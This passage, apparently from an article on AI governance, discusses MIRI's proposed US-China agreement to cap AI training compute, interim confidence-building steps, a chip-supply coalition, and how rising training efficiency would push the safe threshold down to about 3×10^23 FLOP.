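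In the meantime, MIRI suggests smaller steps. The United States and China would start by promising not to use AI to attack each other's critical infrastructure and by tracking the chips in their own territory. Later they would tell each other about large training runs and test ways to verify limits. The two governments have agreed on a hotline, one of the early measures that Scher and colleagues recommended.

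Not every country would need to join the agreement. MIRI argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could deter and detect projects elsewhere. This is plausible for countries that have to import their chips, but the coalition would have to include China, which can make its own.

A gradual approach makes the agreement harder to enforce, because training becomes more efficient while governments prepare. If efficiency triples each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP in late 2026 can achieve about what took 3×10^24 FLOP when Scher and colleagues published their draft. DeepSeek-V3 used roughly that much compute, and they had deliberately set their limit of 10^24 FLOP below that level. To keep the same margin of safety, the agreement would now have to ban runs above about 3×10^23 FLOP, which a group with 16 H100s could reach in a year and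 a half.
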